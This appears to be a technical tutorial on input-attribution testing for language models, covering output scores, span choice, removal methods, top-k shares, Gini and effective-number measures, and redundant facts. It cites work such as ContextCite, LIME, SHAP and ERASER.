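# Testing whether a language model's output depends on a few parts of its input

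## The question, the three criteria and the terms they need

Input attribution traces a machine-learning model's output back to the parts of the input that caused it. For a language model, the input is text, often a question with documents attached, and the result is usually a few highlighted sentences or words. Highlighting text in this way makes a causal claim. It implies that the output would have been different without the highlighted text and, less explicitly, that the rest of the text hardly mattered. Anyone who can run the model can test both claims by deleting parts of the input and running it again.

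Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, gave Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, a 98-sentence Wikipedia article on the climate of Antarctica and asked what the weather is like there in January. The answer put the January temperature at McMurdo Station, on the coast, between −26 °C and −3 °C, and mentioned temperatures around 15 °C along the Antarctic Peninsula. They estimated a weight for each sentence by re-running the model with random sets of sentences deleted. Two sentences, one about the Peninsula and one about McMurdo, got weights of 58.1 and 33.9. The next highest weight was 3.06, for a sentence about precipitation.

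The answer is also wrong. The McMurdo sentence gives monthly means from −26 °C in August to −3 °C in January, so the lower figure is for August, not January. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it, and the McMurdo sentence appears to have caused the answer without supporting it.

Suppose someone claims that two sentences out of 98 caused a model's answer. If the answer stays just as probable after both are deleted, the claim is doubtful, though a third sentence might repeat the same facts. If the answer becomes improbable, the claim is still not established, because deleting some other pair might have had the same effect. A stricter test is to delete the other 96 sentences and check whether the answer remains probable. Deleting each of the two alone and comparing the separate drops in probability with the joint drop shows whether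 each sentence has an effect of its own. Rewriting both sentences while keeping their facts shows whether the answer depended on the facts or on the phrasing.

### Tokens, scores and masks

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. The model computes these probabilities in stages called layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations, and together they make up the model's internal representation of the text.

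Probabilities are awkward to add because they stop at 0 and 1. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), have no such limits. A rise of 2.2 in log-odds takes an answer from 50% to 90%, but a second equal rise takes it only to about 98.8%. Two sentences with equal effects in log-odds would therefore seem to have unequal effects in probability, and each would seem to reduce the other's effect.

The rest is notation. Divide the input into n spans, where a span is a contiguous piece (a word, phrase, sentence or document) that the tester treats as one unit. In the Antarctic case the spans are sentences and n is 98. A mask m = (m₁, …, mₙ) is a list of zeros and ones, with mᵢ = 1 if span i stays in and mᵢ = 0 if it comes out. The output score f(m) is a single number that stands for the model's behaviour on whatever text the mask leaves, for example the log-odds of the original answer. The total effect is the score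 with everything present minus the score with everything removed:

Δ = f(1, …, 1) − f(0, …, 0)

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe a difference of this kind, prediction minus baseline, as the quantity that most additive methods try to divide among the features. They also argue that every attribution method makes assumptions. The notation here already depends on one about what "removed" means, since deleting a sentence is a different experiment from replacing it with a placeholder.

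With 98 spans there are 2⁹⁸ possible masks, about 3 × 10²⁹. That is too many to run, so every claim about f is based on a sample. Testers commonly draw masks at random, keeping each span with a fixed probability called the keep rate.

### Locality, additivity and compression

**Locality** is the property that a few spans account for most of the total effect. The analysis of Boolean functions, which studies functions of zeros and ones, has a strict version of this property. *Junta Distance Approximation with Sub-Exponential Queries* (2021) defines a k-junta as a function that depends on only k of its inputs. A language model will rarely ignore a sentence completely, so in practice locality is a matter of how close f comes to a function of a few spans.

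**Additivity** is the property that the score is close to a sum of separate contributions:

f(m) ≈ b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Here b is the score of the empty text and wᵢ is what span i contributes, whichever other spans are present. An interaction is the part of a joint effect that this sum leaves out. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that six explanation methods then in use all produce explanations of this additive form. Because the form is built into these methods, they return a list of weights for any model, including one whose behaviour no list of weights can describe. SHAP, the method the paper proposed, makes the weights sum to the difference between the output and a base value by construction, so a matching total is not evidence that the model is additive.

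**Compression** means that a short description predicts the score, including on masks nobody has run yet. The description's length can be measured in bits. Saying which two of 98 sentences matter takes about 12 bits, plus a few more for their weights, whereas an explanation with 98 separate weights is many times longer. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, gives the practical reason for wanting a short description. If hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly, no user can be expected to see why the model gave its output, even when shown every weight. LIME therefore trades accuracy against a penalty for complexity, such as the number of non-zero weights.

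An explanation should be short, but it must also help people understand and predict well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tie understanding to compression but point out that a zip file does not obviously help anyone understand the data inside it. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, combine brevity with accuracy by defining an explanation as a low-complexity model that approximates the original with high fidelity on a suitable region of inputs.

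### Four small functions

The claim that two sentences matter does not imply that their effects add up, or vice versa, though the two claims are easy to confuse. Four invented functions of nine spans show this. Each function gives the full text a score of 1 and the empty text a score of 0, so the total effect is always 1.

- Single: f = m₁. Only span 1 matters.
- Pair: f = m₁ × m₂. Spans 1 and 2 work only together.
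- Average: f = (m₁ + … + m₉)/9. Every span contributes one ninth.
- Parity: f = 1 if the number of spans present is odd, and 0 if it is even.

| Function | Span 1 removed | Spans 1 and 2 removed | Only span 1 kept | Only spans 1 and 2 kept | Local? | Additive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| Average | 8/9 | 7/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 | no | yes |
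| Parity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | no |

The column for removing span 1 is the commonest experiment in practice, and it gives the same result for three of the four functions. Under parity, deleting span 1 wipes out the whole effect, which looks like perfect locality until one notices that deleting any other single span does it too. In the pair function, the two separate deletions cost 1 each and the joint deletion also costs 1, so the separate effects sum to twice the real one. (A weighted sum can still account for a good part of the variance of the pair function over random masks, so failures of additivity are easy to miss.)

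Shapley values, which SHAP is based on, do not solve this problem. A span's Shapley value is the change in output when it is added, averaged over all orders of adding the spans. The nine spans play identical roles in the parity function and their values must sum to 1, so each gets 1/9. Each span also gets 1/9 in the average function, which these weights describe perfectly even though they are useless for describing parity.

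Ordinary language has examples similar to the pair function. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" from a film review. Masking "never" turns the praise into a complaint. Methods that score one word at a time assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" separately, although neither word is praise on its own.

Compression is a separate property from locality and additivity. All four functions can be described in one line, including parity, which is neither local nor additive. The descriptions are this short because they can use words like "odd" and "average". If an explanation can only be a list of spans with weights, the average needs nine entries and parity can't be described at all. If the nine contributions were unrelated numbers, no change of vocabulary would shorten the list.

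Kang and colleagues write every score as a weighted sum of parity functions over subsets of the spans. They call f sparse if only a few of these terms matter, and low-degree if the terms that matter involve few spans each. Parity over all nine spans is a single term, so it is as sparse as possible, but it also has the highest possible degree. Real models seem to have lower degree, since Kang and colleagues found that the important terms mostly involved fewer than five inputs. Parity over a long text is therefore mainly useful for showing how the tests can fail, and an auditor is unlikely to encounter it in practice.

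### Wording or meaning

Masking a span can show that it matters without showing which of its properties matter. For example, deleting a sentence removes both the facts it states and its particular wording.

Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. When asked whether it is true or false that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly chose "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". Butler, Kang and colleagues later reported in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) that swapping "trolley" for "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. Their own method had identified a joint effect of both occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever". When they replaced all four words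 with synonyms, the failure rate fell to nearly zero.

The puzzle still described the same situation, so the error depended on how the text was worded. Kang and colleagues suspect that the model had over-fitted to the original dilemma. That seems right to me for a puzzle this familiar, though the evidence is one puzzle and one model. The case also counts against the single-word highlight, which marked a word that had little effect by itself.

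Paraphrase invariance turns this into a criterion. An output or an internal representation is paraphrase-invariant if rewording the input changes it little and changing the input's meaning changes it more. The second condition is needed because a representation that never changed would meet the first. A model's internal representations may not have this property. In experiments on Google's Gemma-3-27B, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) finds that script has the most influence on features extracted from the activations, followed by wording, language and meaning.

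### Two other uses of "local"

In most of the literature on explanation, "local" refers to a neighbourhood of one input. For LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues require local fidelity, meaning that the explanation must match the model's behaviour near the input being explained but may fail elsewhere. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour in general. Neither term specifies how many spans the output depends on. An explanation of the average function that gives nine equal weights for one text is local in this sense, even though the effect it describes is spread over the whole input. A model that always decided by the opening sentence would depend on only one span, but a description of that dependence would be global because it would hold for every input.

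Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, instead talk about localizing a behaviour in the network's components. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, has one track for finding the components that form a pathway from input to output and another for finding where the network holds a specific concept. In one example, entrants try to locate the carried "one" of an addition problem in the activations at the second number. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) scores entries by intervening on the network's internal features and on an explicit causal model of the task, then counting how often the network and the causal model give the same output. It removes no text from the prompt. A model could take its answer from a single sentence and still use components in every layer, so evidence that an output depends on a few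 parts of the input does not show that it depends on a few components, or the reverse.

### What depends on the answer

An auditor who reads a highlighted sentence will probably act on it by correcting the document, filtering a source or clearing the model of having used something it should not. That works when the effect is concentrated in a few parts of the text. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted hostile instructions in the context, their method ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. When the effect is spread over the whole text, the method still ranks some sentence first. With 98 equal contributions, that sentence would carry about 1% of the total effect, and removing it would change almost nothing, but it would be highlighted just like a planted instruction.

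Trying another attribution tool is a weak safeguard because attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The claim that an output depends on a few parts of the input has to be tested directly, on masks and rewordings that were not used to produce the claim.

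The criteria for this test developed separately. Additive weights come from input attribution, exact definitions of dependence on a few inputs from the analysis of Boolean functions, description length from information theory, and paraphrase tests from the study of representations. No established protocol combines them, and the theory doesn't set thresholds for passing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a sentence as relevant if removing it changes the probability of the response by a factor of at least two. Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of words in an explanation at a constant and leave the choice of other values to future work. Both conventions are reasonable. Calling an answer local because three sentences carry 80% of the total effect is also a convention, and anyone who uses it should explain the choice of both numbers, for example by the size of error that the audit can tolerate.

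## Choosing the output score, the spans and the way to remove them

Before running a test, the tester chooses which number to use as the output score, where to divide the input into spans, what to put in place of a removed span, and which masks to run. Each choice can change a result such as "three sentences carry 80% of the effect", even if the model and the text stay the same.

### The output score

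For a question with two short candidate answers, the simplest score is the log-odds of one against the other, ln p(A) − ln p(B). A deletion that only confuses the model tends to lower both probabilities, and the two drops largely cancel in the score. For the same reason, the score largely misses the effect of a sentence that makes both answers more likely, such as an instruction to reply with a single letter.

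In ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the original response fixed, compute the probability of the whole response after each deletion, and convert it to log-odds. This probability is usually tiny, so the log-odds and the log-probability are nearly equal (at p = 0.001 they are −6.907 and −6.908). *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides the log-probability by the number of tokens in the response, which gives the negative log-perplexity. For a single response, this division doesn't change any input sentence's share of the total effect, but it matters when comparing a ten-token answer with a 200-token one.

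Cohen-Wang and colleagues can also score one statement from the middle of a response, holding fixed everything the model wrote before it. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that attributions of this kind capture only the prompt's direct influence and miss its influence through earlier generated tokens. If a model copies a birth date from a document and then works out an age from it, the document may seem irrelevant to the age, because the date is already in the fixed text. Scoring the response from its first token avoids this problem.

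Raw probabilities flatten out near 0 as well as near 1, and the flattening near 0 makes additive effects seem to depend on each other. Suppose an answer starts at log-odds of −6 and three sentences add 3 each. Its probability is 0.2% with none of them, 4.7% with one, 50% with two and 95% with all three. Deleting any one sentence from the full text lowers the log-odds by 3, and deleting all three lowers them by 9. In probability, each single deletion lowers the score by about 45 points, so the three separate drops add up to 136 points, although deleting all three sentences together lowers it by only 95.

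Log scales have a different flaw in that they have no lower limit. A deletion that takes a response's probability from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the log-odds by 6.9, as much as a deletion that takes it from 50% to 0.1%. No user would notice the first change, so it is worth reporting probabilities alongside log-odds for the deletions that determine the conclusion.

Some providers return no probabilities, or only those of the few most likely tokens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that this short list may not be enough, because deleting part of the input can make the original response so improbable that its tokens no longer appear on the list. For one model, IBM's Granite-3.3-8B, they used an API setting that returns the log-probability of every token in the input. With this setting, a tester can send the response as input and get its score from the log-probabilities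 returned.

If the model returns only text, the tester has to score the text. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) lists three ways to do so: check whether the answer is correct, check whether it contains a certain string, or have another model rate it. The tester can also sample several answers for each mask and count how often the original one comes back. With 20 samples and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points, and this noise limits how much variance any surrogate can predict. A count of 0 or 20 out of 20 would give infinite log-odds. Testers usually fix this by adding one half to the counts of matching and non-matching answers, but that caps the score at about ±3.7, so large effects look smaller than they are.

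The remaining option is to let the model write a new answer for each mask and measure its similarity to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared five similarity measures with the log-probability score on news summaries written by DistilBART, a small summarization model. The five measures gave broadly similar rankings of the article's parts, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.95, but their correlations with the log-probability ranking were only 0.43 to 0.58. Some disagreement is expected because, when the model restates the same facts in new words, similarity stays high while the probability of the original wording falls. The measures closest to the log-probability ranking were BERTScore, which matches words by their meaning in context, and a plain similarity of sentence embeddings.

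In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought the BERTScore explanations were more faithful, and 35% thought the log-probability ones were. The survey measured which explanations looked convincing, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues distinguish from fidelity. In their automated tests, the log-probability score held up best across different ways of evaluating it, and they recommend it wherever it is available.

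### The spans

In a text of ten sentences with ten words each, one sentence might carry 90% of the total effect. With sentences as spans, the result is clearly local. If the spans are single words instead, and the ten words in that sentence share its effect equally, each carries 9% and it takes ten spans to reach 90%, so the same behaviour looks diffuse.

The two descriptions agree when measured by length, since ten words out of a hundred produce 90% of the effect in both. A locality figure should therefore include both the number of top spans and the amount of text they contain. Monteiro Paes and colleagues face the same problem when comparing methods that split the text differently. They rank pieces by score per token and plot the drop in the output score against the percentage of tokens removed.

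The words in a sentence rarely contribute equally to its effect on the output. If one word is missing from a ten-word sentence about January temperatures, the model can often infer the meaning from the other nine. Deleting each word separately may therefore barely lower the output score, even though deleting the whole sentence removes nearly all of it. Deleting only the word "not" can also lower the score more than deleting the whole sentence that contains it.

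The effects of deleting larger units seem to add up more reliably. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. The effect of deleting a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of deleting its sentences one by one. The two quantities therefore rise and fall together, but they may not be equal, and the result doesn't extend to words within a sentence.

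A sensible span is usually the unit that somebody will act on, such as a document if the remedy is to filter sources or a sentence if it is to edit a text. Using whole documents can make locality trivial, because a prompt with one document has only one candidate. The tester must also decide which parts of the input are never removed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues exempt punctuation, the prompt template and, in question answering, the question itself. The score with every span removed is then the score for the question alone, which reflects whatever the model already knew.

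Their system, MExGen, combines levels through a coarse-to-fine search:

1. Score every sentence.
2. Rescale the scores to run from −1 to 1, and select the sentences that are both among the top k and above a threshold.
3. Split the selected sentences into phrases or words, leave the others whole, and score again.

For DistilBART's summaries, k was 3 and the threshold was about one third. For question answering on short paragraphs, the system split only the top sentence. Splitting only the top sentences greatly reduces the number of runs on long texts. If each of the 98 sentences in the Antarctic article had 20 words, deleting every word in turn would take 1,960 runs. Deleting every sentence in turn, and then every word of the top three, would take 158.

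The search examines individual words only in sentences that score high in the first pass. If two sentences state the same fact, deleting either one alone changes the output little, so neither scores high and the search never tests the words that matter. A tester who suspects repetition should delete groups of similar sentences together before trusting the first pass.

### What takes the place of a removed span

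"Without this sentence" can mean several things, and the options differ in what the tester learns.

| Removal | The output is compared with what the model would do if... | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | the span had never been there | Neighbouring text runs together; grammar breaks when spans are words |
| Placeholder or mask token | the text visibly had something missing | The model may react to the placeholder |
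| Attention mask | the model could not read the span | Positions can keep a gap that ordinary text never has |
| Neutral replacement | the span were about something irrelevant | The result depends on the replacement chosen |
| Resampling | the span held some other plausible text | The generator may restore the missing information |

Researchers commonly remove sentences by deleting them. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang and colleagues) does this and mentions placeholders as an alternative. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) instead blocks attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens, so that every layer ignores the removed tokens.

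Resampling, which fills the gap with a generator's guess, can measure only what a word adds to its surroundings. If "Paris" is removed from "The capital of France is Paris" and the generator puts it back, the output doesn't change and the word looks unimportant. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried filling gaps with words from BERT, a model trained to guess missing words, and found no measurable benefit over dropping the words. They note that Pham and colleagues reported mixed results with the same approach in 2022.

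All of these methods can produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. A text with half its sentences missing has pronouns that refer to nobody and conclusions without premises. If the score falls, it may be because information was lost or because the remaining text is unusual.

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate these causes for the internal components of a network. They call the loss of information "deletion" and the misleading effect of the replacement value "spoofing". Their method replaces a component A with one constant value for all inputs, and chooses the constant that keeps the model's outputs as close as possible to the originals:

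a* = argminₐ E[ L(M_A(X, a), M(X)) ]

Here M(X) is the model's normal output on input X, M_A(X, a) is its output with A set to a, and L measures the difference between them. E is the average over the inputs of some task. Any replacement that is independent of the input removes all the information A carried about it. On average, a random replacement cannot cause less damage than the best constant, a*. The damage from a* is therefore the smallest possible when all of that information is removed, and Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond it to spoofing.

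They measured this on GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as setting the component to zero, 18% as much as using its value from another random input, and 33% as much as using its mean. On that reading, about nine tenths of the damage from setting the component to zero had nothing to do with lost information.

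These percentages can't be assumed to hold for sentences in a prompt, because they come from a different kind of test on a different kind of object. The reasoning still applies, and it suggests an easy check, removing the same span in two ways. If deleting a sentence lowers the log-odds by 5.0 and replacing it with an irrelevant sentence of similar length lowers them by 4.8, lost information is the likely cause. If deletion lowers them by 4.0 and replacement by 0.5, the larger drop probably reflects damage to the text around the gap, or else the replacement supplied some of the missing information. Agreement is weaker evidence when both edits leave the text odd in the same way, so the two methods should differ as much as possible. Optimal ablation is harder to apply to a span of text, because it needs gradients and many inputs that share the same slot. A reusable prompt template might provide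 such inputs, but a single document would not.

An earlier response to the problem was to retrain the model. Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", for image classifiers in 2019. It removes the pixels that an attribution method ranks as important from the training and test images, trains a new classifier on the altered images and measures how far accuracy falls. The altered images are no longer unfamiliar to the classifier, but it is a different model and may learn to use parts of the image that the original did not use. ROAR can therefore show whether an attribution method finds informative pixels, but not what one language model did with one document. Retraining a large model for such a test would also be very expensive.

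### Which masks to run

The simplest design removes one span at a time. It takes n + 1 runs for n spans and leaves the text almost intact, which limits how unusual the input becomes. However, it can't be used to distinguish separate effects from joint ones, as we saw with the pair and parity functions.

ContextCite draws masks uniformly, so each sentence is kept with probability one half. For the 98 sentences of the Antarctic article it used only 32 masks, which is fewer than the number of unknown weights. This works because the fitting method, LASSO, pushes small weights to zero, which is reasonable if few sentences matter. The resulting list of sentences is short partly because LASSO assumes that few matter, so it needs to be confirmed on masks that were not used in the fit. Uniform masks keep about 49 of the 98 sentences, give or take 5, and almost never 90. They therefore provide evidence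 about texts with roughly half their sentences removed, and an additive model may fit better or worse when more or fewer sentences are kept.

MExGen's variant of LIME stays near the full text by removing at most two or three units at once, and it uses five to ten masks per unit. On DistilBART's summaries, it found influential passages better than standard LIME did with the same number of runs. Removing one unit at a time did almost as well. Its area under the curve of output damage, measured up to 20% of tokens removed, was 13.1, compared with 13.6 for MExGen's variant. The extra runs therefore help little if the only goal is to find the top spans.

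| Design | Runs | For 98 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One span at a time | n + 1 | 99 |
| Uniform subsets with a sparse fit | set by the tester | 32 in ContextCite |
| At most two or three spans removed | 5n to 10n | 490 to 980 |
| Every single span and every pair | 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 | 4,852 |
| Every subset | 2ⁿ | about 3 × 10²⁹ |

Running every subset is feasible when the prompt has few parts. Lauziere and colleagues tested two open models on the sum "3+2=". Before the sum they put one of seven instructions or none, and any combination of ten worked examples, five of which were wrong, for a total of 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts. The parts' separate effects explained 72% of the variation in the score for Mistral-7B and 77% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Most of the remaining variation presumably comes from parts whose effects do not add up on the score's scale. Gaps in the sampling of masks cannot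 explain it, because the prompts covered every combination and the score came from token probabilities.

For long inputs, even n + 1 runs of a large model can take a lot of compute. AttriBoT approximates the one-at-a-time scores with several shortcuts. A language model's internal values for a token depend only on the tokens before it, so after deleting sentence 50 the tester can reuse the computation for sentences 1 to 49. This saves about half the work in theory and made the runs 1.6 times faster in practice. AttriBoT can also score paragraphs first and discard those with low scores, or use a smaller model from the same family to score the large model's response. On HotpotQA, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and the scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88.

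Together, the shortcuts gave speedups of more than 300 times. Liu and colleagues report that a 300-fold speedup lowered agreement with human annotations of the important sentences by only 10%, measured by how high those sentences ranked. In an audit, it is safer to use a small model as a filter and have the large model score the spans that remain. The ten spans that the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest included 85% of those with outlying effects on the large model. The missing 15% matter if the audit is meant to show that no other spans had an effect.

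*Learning to Attribute with Attention* introduces AT2, a method that uses attention to predict the effects of removing spans without removing anything. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which assigns its own weights to the earlier tokens. AT2 learns one coefficient per head and predicts a span's effect by multiplying its attention weights by those coefficients and adding up the results. Learning the coefficients takes 2,000 example texts with 32 random masks each, or about 64,000 runs. After that, scoring a new text takes less than half the time of a single run, and the accuracy is comparable to fitting a separate additive model on 32 or more masks. AT2 uses less total compute than fitting a separate model with 32 runs per text once there are more than about 2,000 texts to score. Coefficients learned on a general dataset worked about as well as task-specific ones, but averaging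 the heads worked poorly for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini.

AT2 suits a service that highlights sources for thousands of answers a day. An auditor with one disputed answer gains little from it, because they still have to delete the highlighted spans and run the model to find out whether the prediction was right.

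## Measuring how much of the effect the top spans carry

Once the tester has fixed the score, the spans and the removal method, the claim that a few spans produced an output becomes a claim about the size of a fraction. That fraction is the fall in the score when the tester removes those spans together, divided by the total effect Δ.

Testers usually start by ranking the spans by their leave-one-out effects. The effect of span i is the fall in the score when that span alone is missing:

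eᵢ = f(all) − f(all except i)

These effects give an order but not a share, because separate effects may not add up. In the pair function they sum to twice the total effect. The tester therefore has to remove the top k spans in a single edit:

share removed(k) = [f(all) − f(all except the top k)] / Δ

The whole procedure has five steps.

1. Run the model on the full text and on the text with every span removed, and take the difference Δ.
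2. Remove each span in turn and rank the spans by eᵢ.
3. Remove the top span, then the top two together, then the top three, and so on.
4. Divide each drop by Δ and plot the result against k.
5. Repeat step 3 many times with k spans picked at random, and plot the average and the spread on the same axes.

The top-k and random curves both start at 0 and reach 100% when k equals n. If the score is additive, the random curve follows the straight line k/n on average. If the spans also have equal effects, the top-k curve lies on that line too, so a gap between the curves is evidence for locality. The random spans should be about as long as the top ones, since otherwise the gap may only reflect the amount of text removed.

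Spans can be ranked without leave-one-out runs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) is one of several attempts to get all the leave-one-out values from fewer model calls, and it includes a proof that holds if the model satisfies a stability condition. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) rank tokens by gradients in one backward pass, then check the ranking by blanking the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens. A poor ranking makes the top-k curve rise too slowly, so the output may seem to depend on more of the input than it does.

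Published evaluations often report only the numerator, under the name top-k log-probability drop. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) defines it as L(C) − L(C without the top k), where L is the average log-likelihood of the response and C is the full context. In one of its comparisons, removing three random segments lowered L by 0.107, and removing the top three lowered it by 0.802 to 0.917, depending on the attribution method. In another, the random drop was 0.269 and the attribution methods' drops ranged from 0.719 to 0.994. These methods clearly find influential segments, but the drops don't show how much of the total effect those segments carry. A drop of 0.9 could be nearly all of a total effect of 1 or a tenth of a total effect of 9. The metric is meant for comparing rankings, since removing the units that contribute most should reduce the likelihood most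 (*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, 2026).

### Removing the top spans and keeping only them

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They call such a passage a rationale, and they proposed two measures of whether a classifier really relied on the rationale that an explanation gives:

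comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

Here p is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency, since sufficiency measures what is lost when the model sees nothing else. It is easier to compare the two if both are shares of the total effect:

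share kept(k) = [f(only the top k) − f(none)] / Δ

When the score is a probability, this equals 1 − sufficiency/Δ, and the share removed equals comprehensiveness/Δ.

Because no single k suits texts of different lengths, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They also report scores for random rankings, which help interpret some of the other results. On film reviews, LIME's ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for random tokens. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, LIME scored 0.437 and random tokens 0.081. On CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense, a ranking by attention weights scored 0.080, only slightly above the 0.072 for random tokens.

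For an additive score, the share removed and the share kept are equal at every k. When they differ, the difference has a direction. For span 1 of the pair function, which works only together with span 2, the shares are 100% and 0%. If two spans state the same fact, removing one costs nothing and keeping one is enough, so the shares are 0% and 100%. A tester who plots only the removal curve would call the first case perfectly local and might miss the second altogether. (Searching for the smallest set that preserves the output is a separate problem with its own methods.)

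### Putting a number on concentration

This example uses two invented sets of leave-one-out effects for ten spans, measured in nats. A nat is one unit on a natural-log scale, so losing one nat divides a probability by about 2.7. In both sets, the effects are additive and sum to 10 nats.

- Concentrated: 6, 2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1
- Even: 1 for every span

The top-k share of the concentrated set is 60% for k = 1 and 85% for k = 3. For the even set it is 10% and 30%.

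The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, needs no choice of k. Sort the sizes of the effects from smallest to largest, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ, and compute

G = 2(1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n × sum of the xᵢ) − (n + 1)/n

For the concentrated set the weighted sum is 89.4, so G = 178.8/100 − 1.1 = 0.69. For the even set the sum is 55, so G = 110/100 − 1.1 = 0. The maximum value of G is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for ten spans.

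The effective number of spans is the squared sum of the effect sizes divided by the sum of their squares:

n_eff = (Σ|eᵢ|)² / Σeᵢ²

The squares in the concentrated set sum to 40.68, which gives 100/40.68 ≈ 2.5. The squares in the even set sum to 10, which gives 100/10 = 10.

| Measure | Concentrated | Even | Concentrated, plus 90 idle spans | Even, plus 90 idle spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
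| Top-3 share | 85% | 30% | 85% | 30% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.69 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Effective number of spans | 2.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |

The last two columns add 90 spans that have no effect. The Gini coefficient of the even set rises from 0 to 0.90, although the same ten spans share the effect equally. A high Gini coefficient on a long text can therefore mean that most of the text is irrelevant to the output, even if the relevant part contains dozens of spans. This makes the coefficient a poor measure for comparing texts of different lengths, or the same text divided into spans in two different ways.

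The effective number doesn't have this problem, but it understates a long tail of small effects. If one span contributes 5 nats and fifty others contribute 0.1 each, n_eff is 3.9, but the top four spans carry only 53% of the total. Reporting it next to a top-k share is safer. Both the Gini coefficient and the effective number are computed from the leave-one-out effects, so they describe the output only as well as those effects do.

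### Two spans that state the same fact

Suppose sentences 4 and 9 of a ten-sentence document both give the year a bridge opened. With the full text, the log-probability of the right year is −0.2, a probability of 82%. Removing either sentence alone leaves the log-probability at −0.2, because the other still gives the year. Removing both lowers it to −4.2, a probability of 1.5%. Each of the two sentences therefore has a leave-one-out effect of zero, even though their joint effect is 4 nats.

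Suppose also that sentence 2, which names the bridge, contributes 0.3 nats, and that the other seven sentences have no effect. The total effect is then 4.3 nats. Sentence 2 ranks first with a share of 7%, every other sentence ties at zero, and the removal curve stays at 7% until both dated sentences happen to be removed. The output depends almost entirely on one fact, but these results make that dependence look diffuse.

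The tester can check for this problem by adding up the leave-one-out effects. Here the ten effects sum to 0.3, while the total effect is 4.3. If the effect were diffuse but additive, the two numbers would be equal. When the sum falls far short of the total, some spans are probably redundant with each other, and the tester can look for them by ranking the spans a second way, by the effect of adding each one alone to the empty text. Sentence 4 alone has an effect of 4 nats, and so does sentence 9. This second ranking takes another n runs and misses spans that have an effect only in combination, such as the two in the pair function.

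In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often long documents that mix text and charts state a required fact in more than one place. For 19.5% of questions in a test sample from one benchmark, the document stated a required fact in a second place, typically in a sentence that repeats a value from a chart. In their pooled sample, the figure for financial reports was 14 of 26. Claude, an AI model, did the annotation. Two human reviewers rechecked part of it and found that Claude missed copies more often than it reported false ones.

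They then gave four models six pages that included both the annotated location and the copy. When they masked only the annotated location, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When they masked every location, 20% to 53% did. So for 41% to 56% of the correct answers, masking only one region would have made that region look unnecessary even though the answer depended on the fact. Random masks of the same area had this kind of effect in at most about 10% of cases. The samples are small, with 25 to 32 answers per model from a selected set of questions, and two of the four models failed a check on whether masking removed the information, but neither weakness easily explains a gap this wide.

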